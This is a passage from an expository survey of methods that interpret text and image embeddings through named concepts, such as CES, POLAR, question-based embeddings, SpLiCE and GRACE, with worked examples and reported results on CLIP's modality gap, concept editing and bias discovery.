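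When the classifiers were random forests, which combine many small decision trees, they agreed on 87 percent of the news items in AG News but only 61 percent of the posts in 20 Newsgroups, which has 20 classes. Part of the disagreement probably arises because a decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it would behave somewhat differently even on a rotated copy of the same embeddings. Classifiers that compare each text with the five most similar training texts are less sensitive to rotation, and they agreed on 92 percent of the items in AG News and 82 percent of the posts in 20 Newsgroups.

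Simhi and Markovitch themselves point out that even perfect agreement would not show that the concepts explain anything. Suppose someone names each of an embedding's 768 coordinates with a random English word. Every name is a familiar word, and a classifier trained on the renamed coordinates agrees with the original on every text because the numbers are the same, but a reader learns nothing about the embedding from the names.

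To rule this out, they tested whether people could predict the classifier's answers from the concepts alone. For each text, three graduate students saw only the three highest-scoring concepts left after a selection step that kept a fifth of the list. They did not see the text or any training examples. They chose between two possible classes, and the majority vote was taken as their answer. The test used 20 texts from each of three datasets and 17 from a fourth.

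The classifier had labeled ten texts in each dataset correctly and the rest incorrectly. Raters who always identified the correct class would therefore agree with it only about half the time, as would raters who saw random words. For raters to agree with it more often, the concepts have to reflect how the encoder represents the text, even when that representation leads the classifier to the wrong class.

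The raters agreed with the random forest on 85 percent of the texts from AG News, 80 percent from BBC News, and 65 percent from each of Yahoo and the medical dataset Ohsumed. The last two results could easily be luck, because guessing would match at least 13 of 20 answers about 13 percent of the time. But across all four datasets, the raters matched 57 of 77 answers, which is very unlikely by chance.

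Simhi and Markovitch then replaced the students with three text encoders, which chose the class whose name was closest to the three concepts. This let them compare CES with a more serious way of naming coordinates, which gives each coordinate the word or concept whose embedding has the largest value at that coordinate. CES had the highest agreement in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The concepts can also show differences between encoders. For "Manhattan Project", the top concepts from SBERT were "City-states", "New York City nightlife" and "Theatre by city", while the top concepts from another encoder, ST5, all concerned nuclear technology. SBERT's embedding of the phrase had a cosine of 0.74 with "New York" and 0.49 with "Nuclear bomb". This suggests that SBERT's embedding reflected the word "Manhattan" rather than the phrase's nuclear meaning, but it doesn't independently confirm the CES result,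 because CES uses the same cosines.

### Scales between opposites

A similarity to "Hot" doesn't show whether a text is about heat or about temperature in general. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, use pairs of opposites instead, an idea from psychological questionnaires that ask people to place a word on scales such as cold to hot. Each scale is the difference between the vectors of two antonyms:

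dᵢ = emb(pᵢ) − emb(qᵢ)

This is a concept direction from a single matched pair. Where CES would take the dot product with each direction, POLAR looks for coefficients that rebuild the word's vector w from all the scales together:

w = c₁d₁ + … + c_N d_N, solved by c = (Dᵀ)⁺w

The rows of D are the N directions, and ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. It gives the best approximation when there is no exact solution, and the solution with the smallest coefficients when there are many.

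Suppose the step from cold to hot is (2, 0), the step from soft to hard is (1, 1), and "Alaska" is at (−2, 1). Since −1.5×(2, 0) + 1×(1, 1) = (−2, 1), POLAR gives Alaska −1.5 for heat and 1 for hardness. The dot product of Alaska with the soft-to-hard step is −1, which would make Alaska soft. The two hardness scores differ because the scales overlap, with a cosine of 0.71, and POLAR accounts for Alaska's coldness when computing its hardness.

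As a result, every score depends on the whole list of pairs. If we drop the cold–hot pair from the example, the best coefficient for hardness changes from 1 to −0.5, so Alaska moves from hard to soft even though neither its vector nor the hardness scale has changed. In CES, by contrast, adding a concept may change the ranking, but it doesn't change any other concept's score.

Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 antonym pairs and word vectors with 300 coordinates. Because there were far more pairs than coordinates, many sets of coefficients could rebuild the same vector. When the number of pairs is close to 300, the equations are nearly degenerate, so small differences between vectors change the coefficients a lot. The researchers called the results in this range meaningless and left them out of their plots.

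Classifiers worked about as well on the new coordinates as on the original ones. With Word2Vec word vectors, accuracy fell from 94.7 to 92.2 percent for separating baseball from hockey articles, and rose from 81.2 to 84.9 percent for separating atheist from Christian articles. But the argument about arbitrary names applies here too, because rewriting 300 numbers in terms of 1,468 scales should lose little or nothing even if the scales are meaningless.

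Their test with people is therefore more informative. For each of 100 words, three annotators saw POLAR's five scales with the largest coefficients and five random ones from the bottom half of the list. Each annotator picked the five of these ten that best described the word. The scale with the most votes was one of POLAR's five for 88 percent of the words, compared with 50 percent by chance. The two scales with the most votes were both among POLAR's five for 67 percent of the words, compared with 22 percent by chance. The random scales were easy to reject, so the test shows that POLAR's top scales are better than clearly irrelevant ones, but not that they are the best available.

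Some top scales were wrong. For "unlock", the annotators favoured fee–freebie and power–weakness, while POLAR's top five included foolish–intelligent and curve–square. Mathew and colleagues blame the texts used to train the word vectors. The choice of pairs could also be responsible. If the list has no good scale for "unlock", such as open–closed, the pseudo-inverse has to rebuild the vector from the other scales.

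### Describing a typical example

Ordering foods by sweetness requires a vector for the feature "sweet". A difference of means based on a few examples is unreliable, because the vector may represent "yellow" if the only sweet example is a banana. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) embed a description of a prototype, "a very sweet food", so they need no examples. They measure a food's sweetness by the dot product of that embedding with the food's embedding, for example that of "food item banana".

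This worked poorly at first. The researchers compared pairs of foods on six features, such as sweetness and bitterness. With vectors from the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3, the method identified the food with more of the feature 53.5 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The best ready-made embedding model they tried reached 62.5 percent. Part of the problem was that the general descriptions lay in a different region from the foods, as a plot of the vectors showed.

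Kumar and colleagues therefore retrained the model on 123 properties supplied by GPT-4o, such as "a long river". For each property, training moved the description towards the average of seven examples, such as the Nile and the Amazon, and away from four wrong descriptions, such as "a short river". Accuracy on the foods rose to 72.4 percent, although this training was not specifically about taste. After further training on human ratings from other fields, including rocks, smells and music, the model's sweetness scores correlated at 0.75 with people's ratings of 590 foods. One of its clearest mistakes was placing coffee with sugar far too high.

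The improvement came from changing the encoder, so the scores describe the new embeddings rather than the original ones. The poor result before retraining is also a reason for caution about CES, because a category name and a full document are different kinds of text, and the encoder may separate them for that reason alone. Kumar and colleagues tried to align the embeddings of names and documents with a linear map, which would have left the encoder unchanged, but their first attempts were not competitive.

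### Answers to questions as coordinates

Another approach is to give each coordinate a meaning from the start. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Does the input mention time?", and used the answers, written as 1 or 0, as the embedding. They used these embeddings to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. Embeddings built from 29 questions predicted this activity slightly better than an older set of 985 interpretable features (an average correlation of 0.122 against 0.118).

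These embeddings replace an ordinary encoder's vector instead of explaining it, because the language model reads the text directly. Its answers can also be wrong. When asked whether texts were about mathematical research, the models also answered yes for most texts from other quantitative fields. Each question originally required a separate call to a language model. However, a single smaller model trained to answer all 674 candidate questions at once gave the same answer 88.5 percent of the time.

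General-purpose versions need thousands of questions, which is too many for a person to read. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) address this with a hierarchy in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*. They grouped 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then divided the clusters into smaller ones three more times. For each cluster, a language model wrote ten questions whose answer is "yes" for texts inside the cluster and "no" for texts outside it. Removing near-duplicates left 861 questions at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth.

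Each question also has a more general parent question, chosen using a model that predicts whether one statement follows from another. An explanation of why two texts are similar lists the parents of the questions answered "yes" for both. For two texts about low blood pressure, for example, "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" replaced both a question about health and one about clinical or educational information. This shortens the list, but the parent is less specific than the original question, and a "yes" to the original doesn't always strictly imply a "yes" to the parent.

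The table compares these embeddings with AnglE, an ordinary encoder with 1,024 coordinates. The similarity scores are rank correlations with human judgments, multiplied by 100. The search scores measure how well the top ten results are ranked, with 100 as the maximum.

| Embedding | Text similarity | Search |
|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 85.9 | 56.2 |
| 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 31.6 |
| 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 27.3 |
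| 861 questions | 74.3 | 16.7 |

The third level is nearly as good as the fourth for similarity, but for search both are far worse than the ordinary encoder and also worse than BM25, a traditional word-matching method that scored 43.2. Search often depends on specific names and facts, which general questions are unlikely to capture.

In this version, however, the answers depend on an ordinary embedding. A language model answers each question for about 100 texts, and a small network with one hidden layer learns to predict the answers from the texts' embeddings. The small networks then answer all the questions. Each network is a probe, so the result is closer to an explanation of the original embedding than its purpose suggests. It also has the weaknesses of probes, and 100 examples are few for embeddings of this size.

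An embedding can score well without using named concepts. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) describes a text by its similarity to 500 sample texts, chosen to be far apart from one another. With AnglE as the encoder, it scored 82.8 on the same similarity tests, higher than any of the question-based embeddings. But as the researchers acknowledge, a similarity of 0.83 to some unrelated paragraph is harder to interpret than the answer to a question.

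### Overlapping concepts, missing concepts and wording

CES scores each concept separately, so related concepts tend to appear together. In the refined list for the sentence about a contagious virus, the fourth and fifth concepts were "COVID-19 pandemic in Europe" and "COVID-19 pandemic in Asia". They add little to "Viruses" and "Disease outbreaks", and might mislead a reader into thinking the sentence mentions Europe and Asia. Sparse decomposition reduces the repetition by selecting a few concepts that together rebuild the embedding.

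A list can also lack the concept that matters. Simhi and Markovitch tested only classification by topic because their Wikipedia categories lacked the concepts needed for sentiment. The CES output does not show when this happens, since some concept always has the highest score. Suppose the list contains only "Sports" and "Taxation", at the positions given earlier, and two texts have embeddings (3, 1, 2) and (1, −3, 2). Both texts score 0.80 for "Sports" and −0.09 for "Taxation", so their descriptions are identical. Yet the cosine between the two texts is only 0.29, because they differ in a direction that neither concept covers. Learning the list of concepts from the embeddings is one way to reduce such gaps.

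Rebuilding an embedding from its concept scores shows how much the list of concepts leaves out. In a small sentence encoder, Bidusa and Markovitch replaced an internal vector l of 384 numbers with M⁺Ml, its reconstruction from 100 concepts. The reconstruction loses everything the concepts don't cover, and it is less stable when concepts are strongly correlated. After they retrained the later layers to compensate, classifiers using the modified encoder agreed with those using the original on 93 to 99 percent of texts in three datasets. A hundred concepts therefore preserve enough information for these tasks, but this is another test that arbitrary names could pass.

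They also ran a small test of whether the names mean what they appear to. In a classifier of customer reviews, they reduced the score for "Economy" before the reconstruction. Some negative reviews that complained about prices were then classified as positive, as the name would suggest. They give only a few examples, so it isn't clear how often the change had other effects.

A concept score measures similarity to a particular phrase, so the problem that Opitz and colleagues raise about shared words also applies to concept names. Kumar and colleagues found that even their retrained model was too sensitive to shared words when matching recipes to requests, and had trouble with requests to avoid something. Simhi and Markovitch tried longer names of the form "X such as Y and Z", where Y and Z are subcategories of X, and found that classifier agreement hardly changed. But agreement can't show whether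 the names fit. A better check would be to reword each name in several ways and see whether the same concepts still score highest.

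## Breaking an image-text embedding into a few words

Sparse decomposition approximates an embedding as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large list, and it avoids the near-duplicates in CES descriptions. Researchers have developed this approach mostly on CLIP, an OpenAI model that puts images and texts in the same space, so words can describe the embedding of either a photograph or a sentence.

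### One space for images and texts

According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that came with it. One encoder handles images, another handles text, and each ends with a linear map into the same space. Training uses 32,768 pairs at a time. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and text j divided by a constant τ, and N is the number of pairs, then

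loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is high when image i is closer to its own text than to the other texts, and the second is high when text i is closer to its own image than to the other images. The loss is the contrastive loss of text encoders, applied from image to text and from text to image.

OpenAI first trained a network to predict the exact words of each image's caption. It learned to recognize ImageNet's categories three times as slowly as a network that predicted the words without their order. Training a network to match images with captions was four times as efficient as predicting unordered words. Matching requires only the information that distinguishes the captions in a batch, so an embedding may leave out much of a caption's content.

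Zero-shot classification needs no labelled photographs. It embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for every category and picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. CLIP correctly classified 76.2 percent of ImageNet images this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images. Each sentence's embedding serves as the weight vector of a linear classifier, so a category name replaces the labelled examples that a probe needs. A name alone can be ambiguous, as "crane" is. Putting the names in sentences and averaging over several wordings raised accuracy by almost 5 points across 36 datasets.

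### The modality gap

Images and captions still lie in separate regions of CLIP's space, a separation known as the modality gap. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) found that the average cosine similarity is about 0.3 between two images or between two captions, but about 0 between an image and a caption.

A small example shows how training can leave such a gap. Suppose photographs of a cat and a dog are at (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their captions are at (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). The cat photograph has a cosine of 0 with its own caption and −0.5 with the dog's, so CLIP would match them correctly. Its cosine with the dog photograph is 0.5, higher than with either caption. The loss doesn't penalize this gap, because the third coordinate lowers all four image–text similarities by 0.5, and adding the same number to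 every similarity doesn't change the loss.

*COMET* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation for the gap: two encoders with random starting weights place their outputs in two different narrow cones, and training never brings the cones together.

Centering subtracts the average image vector from every image vector and the average caption vector from every caption vector. In the example, the averages are (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, −1), and both cat vectors become (0.5, −0.5, 0). In CLIP, centering brings the average similarity to zero within and between the two groups. This is nearly automatic because centered vectors average to zero, and it doesn't show that each image vector now coincides with its caption vector.

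Bhalla and colleagues also checked what the subtraction removes by using their method to describe the average image embedding in words. The result was "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words mostly relate to web photographs in general, so centering seems to discard little about what individual images show.

### From an embedding to a handful of words

The method, called SpLiCE, works as follows:

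1. Take the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image–text pairs. Leave out any concept that has a cosine above 0.9 with another, and any phrase that is equally close to the average of its two words.
2. Embed these concepts with CLIP's text encoder, subtract their average and rescale each to length 1. The results are the columns of a matrix C.
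3. Embed the image, subtract the average image embedding and rescale the result to length 1, which gives z.
4. Find the weights w, none of them negative, that minimize

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ

5. List the concepts whose weights are above zero.

The first term measures how badly the weighted concepts rebuild the image's embedding. The second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. With λ around 0.2 to 0.3, between 5 and 20 concepts usually remain. The method needs no training, but it requires solving a new minimization problem for each image.

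Suppose "football" is at (1, 0, 0), "soccer" at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "rain" at (0, 0, 1), and a photograph of a wet football match is at (0.8, 0, 0.6). The photograph's cosine similarities are 0.80 with "football", 0.64 with "soccer" and 0.60 with "rain", so ranking by similarity puts "soccer" above "rain", even though "soccer" is redundant and "rain" is informative. With λ = 0.2, SpLiCE gives "football" a weight of 0.6, "rain" 0.4 and "soccer" 0. Subtracting the weighted "football" and "rain" vectors from the photograph's vector leaves (0.2, 0, 0.2). The dot product of this remainder with "soccer" is 0.16, which is less than λ, so adding "soccer" would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. The rebuilt vector (0.6, 0, 0.4) is shorter than the photograph's, but the cosine similarity between them is 0.998.

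Centering matters here because weights can't be negative. In the cat and dog example, both captions have a third coordinate of −1 and both photographs have +1. Any sum of captions with positive weights has a negative third coordinate, so it can't come close to a photograph.

Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because few concepts have a clear opposite. It is hard to say what minus "tiger" would mean, for example. Even the embeddings of antonyms don't point in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs, their average cosine was 0.72 before centering and 0.14 after. Putting "not" in front of a concept's name changed its embedding surprisingly little, with an average cosine of 0.87 before centering and 0.61 after. Allowing negative weights rebuilt the embeddings slightly better, but the extra concepts often had nothing to do with the image. Without negative weights, though, a SpLiCE description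 can't express that something is absent.

### Four assumptions

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions under which such a decomposition exists:

- Each image or text involves only a few concepts.
- The embedding depends on those concepts alone, and not on non-semantic details such as the lighting or the choice between two synonyms.
- The embedding is linear in the concepts, so each one adds its own vector in proportion to how prominent it is.
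- The two encoders give the same embedding for the same concepts.

They don't claim that these assumptions hold exactly. Their proof also works only if embedding a concept's name produces that concept's vector, which is doubtful for ambiguous names.

To test linearity, they placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank picture and another in the bottom right, embedded the combined picture, and found the weighted sum of the two images' separate embeddings that was closest to the combined embedding. For ImageNet images, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the combined embedding. For captions joined end to end, the weights were 0.59 and 0.47, and the cosine similarity was 0.88.

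The weights are close to the 0.5 that simple averaging would give. However, a cosine of 0.76 leaves 42 percent of the vector's squared length unexplained, and 0.88 leaves 23 percent. The test also combines whole images side by side, so it doesn't show that "red" and "car" add up in the same way when they describe one object, which is closer to what SpLiCE needs.

### Good classification, poor reconstruction

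The rebuilt embeddings work well for classification. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, zero-shot accuracy fell from 90 to 86 percent on Caltech101 (objects) and from 67 to 66 percent on SUN397 (scenes), but it fell further on VOC 2007, from 92 to 83 percent. With 512 concepts, as many as the embedding has coordinates, accuracy on ImageNet was 55.2 percent, the same as with the original embeddings.

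But the rebuilt vectors were not close to the originals. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of vectors rebuilt from 15,000 random directions, although the random directions were much worse for classification.

A rough calculation shows why random directions can approximate an embedding fairly well. In 512 dimensions, the closest of 15,000 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.18 with it. If we subtract that component, pick the direction closest to what remains, and repeat this 20 times, the sum of the subtracted components has a cosine of nearly 0.7 with the original vector. A moderate cosine is therefore no evidence that the words mean anything. But if the words accounted for nearly everything in the embedding, they should give a clearly higher cosine than random directions.

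Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is non-semantic, which would violate their second assumption but wouldn't make an explanation in words any worse. High zero-shot accuracy can't show that the missing part is non-semantic, because zero-shot classification uses only an embedding's similarity to the category names. Anything that doesn't affect those comparisons can be lost without lowering accuracy, whether it is camera noise or the number of dogs in the picture.

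SpLiCE loses some meaningful information. On ImageNet, accuracy dropped noticeably when SpLiCE used few concepts, because many categories are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't express. Adding the category names to the concept list recovered much of the lost accuracy. The line between semantic and non-semantic information is also blurred. The second assumption counts lighting and camera position as non-semantic, yet some SpLiCE descriptions included "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw".

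Retrieval is a harder test because captions contain more detail than category names. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, used CLIP to find the right caption for photographs from the Flickr30k collection. The right caption came first 67 percent of the time with the original embeddings and 36 percent with SpLiCE's. On ImageNet, they measured a drop from 62 to 43 percent, which is larger than the drop Bhalla and colleagues found with a different version of CLIP. The details that distinguish one caption from another are semantic, so the noise explanation can be only partly right.

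### What the two encoders don't share

Zhu and colleagues studied the parts of an embedding that images or sounds don't share with text. They used CLAP models, which do for audio and text what CLIP does for images and text. Their method, COMET, looks for pairs of directions, u for text and v for audio, such that matching texts and recordings tend to score high together and low together. If the rows of T and A are the centred embeddings of matching texts and recordings, the singular value decomposition

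TᵀA = UΣVᵀ

gives all these pairs at once. The columns of U and V are the directions, and Σ lists how strongly the scores in each pair vary together, from strongest to weakest.

In a CLAP model with 1,024 coordinates, this shared variation fell almost to zero within about the first 100 pairs. Zhu and colleagues call those pairs the head and the rest the tail. The tail contributed almost nothing to the similarity between matching texts and recordings, even though the part of the centred text embedding in the tail had an average length of 0.34, compared with 0.77 for the part in the head.

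Keeping only the 100 head scores barely changed retrieval quality. In one test of finding recordings from text, a score that is higher when the right recording ranks nearer the top rose from 27.0 to 27.6. When the directions came from a different dataset than the recordings, the score fell from 42.3 to 40.9.

A second experiment measured how much of the modality gap centering can fix. Zhu and colleagues trained a program to write captions from text embeddings and then gave it audio embeddings, which works only if the two are interchangeable. With only the audio average shifted to the text average, the captions scored 30.8 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Using only the head raised the score to 41.8, close to the 41.1 of a program trained on audio from the start. Correcting the averages closes only part of the gap. The rest comes from the tail and from head directions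 that are slightly misaligned between text and audio.

These results give some support to the idea that much of an embedding is irrelevant to a description in words. A captioning model trained and tested on the audio tail alone scored 7.5, little more than the 5.4 it scored with no recording. But the tail differs from the part SpLiCE misses, which is whatever a few positively weighted words fail to rebuild. That part may include much that both encoders share.

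COMET's directions are also harder to interpret than SpLiCE's words. The sentences that scored highest on the strongest direction described traffic and birdsong together, and those that scored highest on another direction described falling coins and percussion.

### Finding swimwear and removing glasses

SpLiCE can summarize a collection of images by averaging their concept weights. Bhalla and colleagues did this for CIFAR100, a standard set of small labelled pictures. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten strongest concepts for the category "woman". For "man", the only clothing concepts in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked through the 600 pictures in the "woman" category and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

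The check by eye makes this result convincing. The same method gave "doll" as the seventh concept for ImageNet's "kimono" category, although all the pictures showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. The concepts might still describe the embeddings accurately, but they would mislead anyone who took them as a description of the pictures.

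The weights can also be edited. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of celebrities, rebuilt the embeddings from the remaining weights, and classified them. The table gives the classification accuracy.

| | Wearing glasses | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, zero-shot | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| SpLiCE, zero-shot | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| SpLiCE without glasses, zero-shot | 0.69 | 0.96 |
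| Linear probe on the weights | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Same probe without glasses | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The edit mostly affected what it was supposed to, so the label "glasses" isn't arbitrary here. But it is a weaker form of erasure than LEACE, because other words can still carry the same information and no one retrained a classifier on the edited weights to check.

A similar edit reduced a probe's reliance on backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. After Bhalla and colleagues removed "bamboo", "forest" and related concepts, the probe's accuracy on water birds photographed on land rose from 48 to 60 percent, while its accuracy on land birds fell by one percentage point.

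### Learning the directions first and naming them afterwards

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) object that a fixed list of words may not match the directions along which embeddings vary. They also point out that a method can find readable "concepts" in pure noise, so they first test whether the embeddings have any structure to find.

If image vectors gather along certain directions, some choices of axes fit them better than others. Random noise has no such directions, so rotating it makes no meaningful difference. Zhao and colleagues computed two measures of this structure and compared them with the values they got after rotating each image's vector at random. Both measures were far outside the range of the rotated values for ImageNet pictures, but not for pictures of random noise (p = 0.62 and 0.81).

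Their decomposition first finds the k directions that account for most of the variation in a set of embeddings. It then applies Varimax, which rotates these directions so that each image has large scores on a few and near-zero scores on the rest. It does this by maximizing the variance of the squared scores on each direction, summed over all directions. Suppose two images score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two directions. The squared scores on each direction are 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.25. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees would make every squared score 0.5 and the variance zero, so Varimax keeps the original directions. A researcher then names each direction based on the images or sentences that score highest on it.

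With a similar number of concepts, this method rebuilt embeddings much more closely than SpLiCE did. This is largely expected, because its first step chooses directions that lose as little as possible and every image uses all k of them, whereas SpLiCE describes each image with a few words out of 15,000. A higher cosine therefore doesn't mean that the names are better.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a fixed vocabulary must leave an error if no combination of its vectors can produce the true concept directions. This probably doesn't explain SpLiCE's errors, because its fifteen thousand word vectors almost certainly span all 512 dimensions and can therefore be combined to produce any vector. The errors must come mainly from allowing only a few words and only positive weights. A better list of words would help because short combinations would then be enough.

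The learned directions help with editing embeddings. On Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues decomposed the embeddings into 50 concepts and removed those that represented backgrounds. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 38.1 to 60.7 percent on the worst-affected group and from 84.8 to 89.6 percent on average. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts left the worst group at 39.0 percent, so the gain came from removing the backgrounds, not from the compression. On celebrity photographs, the worst group gained less than one point.

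### Keeping the similarities between samples

Peirone and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to rebuild each embedding separately, because a sum of text vectors can't fully reproduce an image vector. Their method, GRACE, tries instead to preserve how similar the images are to one another. It starts from the cosine similarity between an image and each named concept. A small trained network then looks at the image's embedding and multiplies each similarity by a number between 0 and 1, which suppresses irrelevant concepts. A softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The rebuilt embedding is

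z̃ = Σⱼ wⱼ Qcⱼ

where cⱼ is the embedding of concept j and Q is a learned rotation or reflection that moves the concepts towards the images without changing the angles between them. Training minimizes

Σᵢ −log [ exp(z̃ᵢ · zᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̃ᵢ · zₖ/τ) ] + Σᵢⱼ (z̃ᵢ · z̃ⱼ − zᵢ · zⱼ)²

The second sum compares the similarity of each pair of rebuilt embeddings with the similarity of the two originals. It would be zero even if the rebuilt embeddings were a rotated copy of the originals, so it can't by itself keep them near the originals. The first sum does that by requiring each rebuilt embedding to be closer to its own original than to the others. Further penalties favour using few concepts, and using similar concepts for samples of the same category.

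The table compares three methods, with scores in percent. "Predictions kept" measures how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve the original embeddings' predictions, correct or not. EXPLAIN-R takes its evidence for concepts from a separate captioning program.

| | Original CLIP | SpLiCE | EXPLAIN-R | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 61.9 | 42.9 | 50.8 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet, predictions kept | – | 51.3 | 50.2 | 60.2 |
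| Right caption first, Flickr30k | 67.2 | 36.4 | 45.7 | 48.5 |
| Flickr30k, predictions kept | – | 40.3 | 44.5 | 55.2 |

On ImageNet, EXPLAIN-R is the most accurate of the three methods but the worst at preserving CLIP's predictions. This is probably because it takes its concepts from another program's captions, which can describe an image correctly but misdescribe CLIP's embedding of it.

GRACE is better than SpLiCE on every row, but the comparison isn't quite fair because GRACE was trained on ImageNet pictures and used a vocabulary from ImageNet captions, while SpLiCE had no training and used its general list of words. Bhalla and colleagues found that missing species names hurt SpLiCE on ImageNet, so some of GRACE's advantage there may come from its vocabulary. GRACE is still much less accurate than the original embeddings. On a set of 102 kinds of flowers, it was right 32 percent of the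 time, compared with 63 percent for the originals.

GRACE's weights also match human judgments of similarity more closely. People rated how similar two videos were in respects such as main action and location. The average rank correlation with their ratings was 0.56 for GRACE's weights, 0.51 for SpLiCE's and 0.52 for the same encoder without concepts. SpLiCE did better on the main objects in a video, and GRACE's largest gain was on location. GRACE had been trained on videos with labels for the kind of scene, which may have helped.

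SpLiCE spread the information over far more words than GRACE. Classifiers that predicted the activity in a video, such as cooking, used 633 concepts with SpLiCE's weights and 28 with GRACE's. They were also more accurate with SpLiCE's weights, scoring 86 out of 100 compared with 73 for GRACE's. In an example with two similar videos, removing one concept lowered their similarity sharply under SpLiCE but hardly changed it under GRACE. Peirone and colleagues count GRACE's stability as an advantage, which it is if the removed concept was a mistake. It could be a drawback for someone who wants to remove a concept, such as glasses, from an embedding.

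The concept names need checking here too. GRACE gave "casio g" a high weight for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes, and "tokyo" was the strongest concept for rickshaws. Peirone and colleagues treat these as biases that the method uncovered. But GRACE's training rewards any weights that reconstruct the embeddings well, so "casio g" may simply have come to represent devices with a display.

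### Text embeddings after prompt learning

SpLiCE also works on text embeddings, where there is no modality gap to correct. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) used it to study prompt learning, a common way of adapting CLIP to a new task. Prompt learning leaves both encoders unchanged but replaces the words "a photo of a" before each category name with trainable vectors. These vectors don't correspond to any words, so people can't read the resulting prompt.

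They trained such prompts for 11 image datasets, with 16 images per category. Accuracy rose on all of them, by as much as 60 points on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. They then decomposed the text embedding of every category before and after training, using the 10,000 most common caption words.

On average, only 1.6 of the ten strongest words were still among the top ten after training, and 6.8 had dropped below rank 100. For the satellite category "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" were replaced by "defend" and "baseman". For the car "2012 FIAT 500 Convertible", "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "typewriter" moved up. Datasets with larger changes tended to have larger gains in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64, but there were only 11 datasets and EuroSAT was extreme on both measures.

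Kamiya and colleagues caution that some of the turnover in the top ten words may come from the method rather than from training replacing the meaning of the prompts. A close reconstruction, with a cosine of 0.98, took about 450 words, so the top ten are a small part of the description and may not represent the rest. Related words can also stand in for one another, so a slight change in the embedding can replace one word with another.

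"Baseman" also rose to the top ten for a category of lined textures. Lined textures and farmland have little to do with baseball, so the word probably stands in for something the vocabulary has no good name for, as may have happened with POLAR's scales for "unlock". One could measure the instability by adding a little random noise to the original embeddings and counting how many of the top ten words change. Without that baseline, it is hard to say how much of the drop from 10 to 1.6 reflects the training.

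### Describing another encoder in CLIP's words

Many image encoders have no partner for text, so nobody can compare their embeddings with words directly. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connect such an encoder to CLIP with one linear map and a constant. They run the same ImageNet pictures through both encoders and choose W and b to minimize the average of

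‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖²

where f(x) is the other encoder's embedding of picture x and g(x) is CLIP's. Every new picture can then go through the other encoder and the map, and its position in CLIP's space can be compared with any word. Across many pairs of models, such maps accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in the target embeddings.

Encoders trained on ImageNet without labels could then sort pictures into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85 percent accuracy. Most of the encoders tested were better than CLIP at recognizing colours, but barely better than chance at recognizing digits. Moayeri and colleagues also built a classifier that used only an image's similarity to 28 named attributes. It was 93.8 percent accurate, compared with 94.5 percent for a classifier given the true attributes. The similarities predicted the attributes with an average AUC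 of 0.8, which is a better test of whether the names fit than the classifier's accuracy.

It isn't obvious whose concepts these are. If t is CLIP's embedding of a word, the word's score for a picture before any rescaling is

t · (Wᵀf + b) = (Wt) · f + t · b

This is a linear probe on the other encoder, with weights Wt and constant t · b. It was trained on CLIP's embeddings rather than on labelled examples of the concept, but like other probes, it can detect something that only correlates with the concept. Suppose an encoder represented grass but not horses, and 40 percent of the grassy pictures contained a horse, while none of the others did. The best map would give every grassy picture 0.4 on CLIP's horse direction, so the encoder would appear to represent horses.

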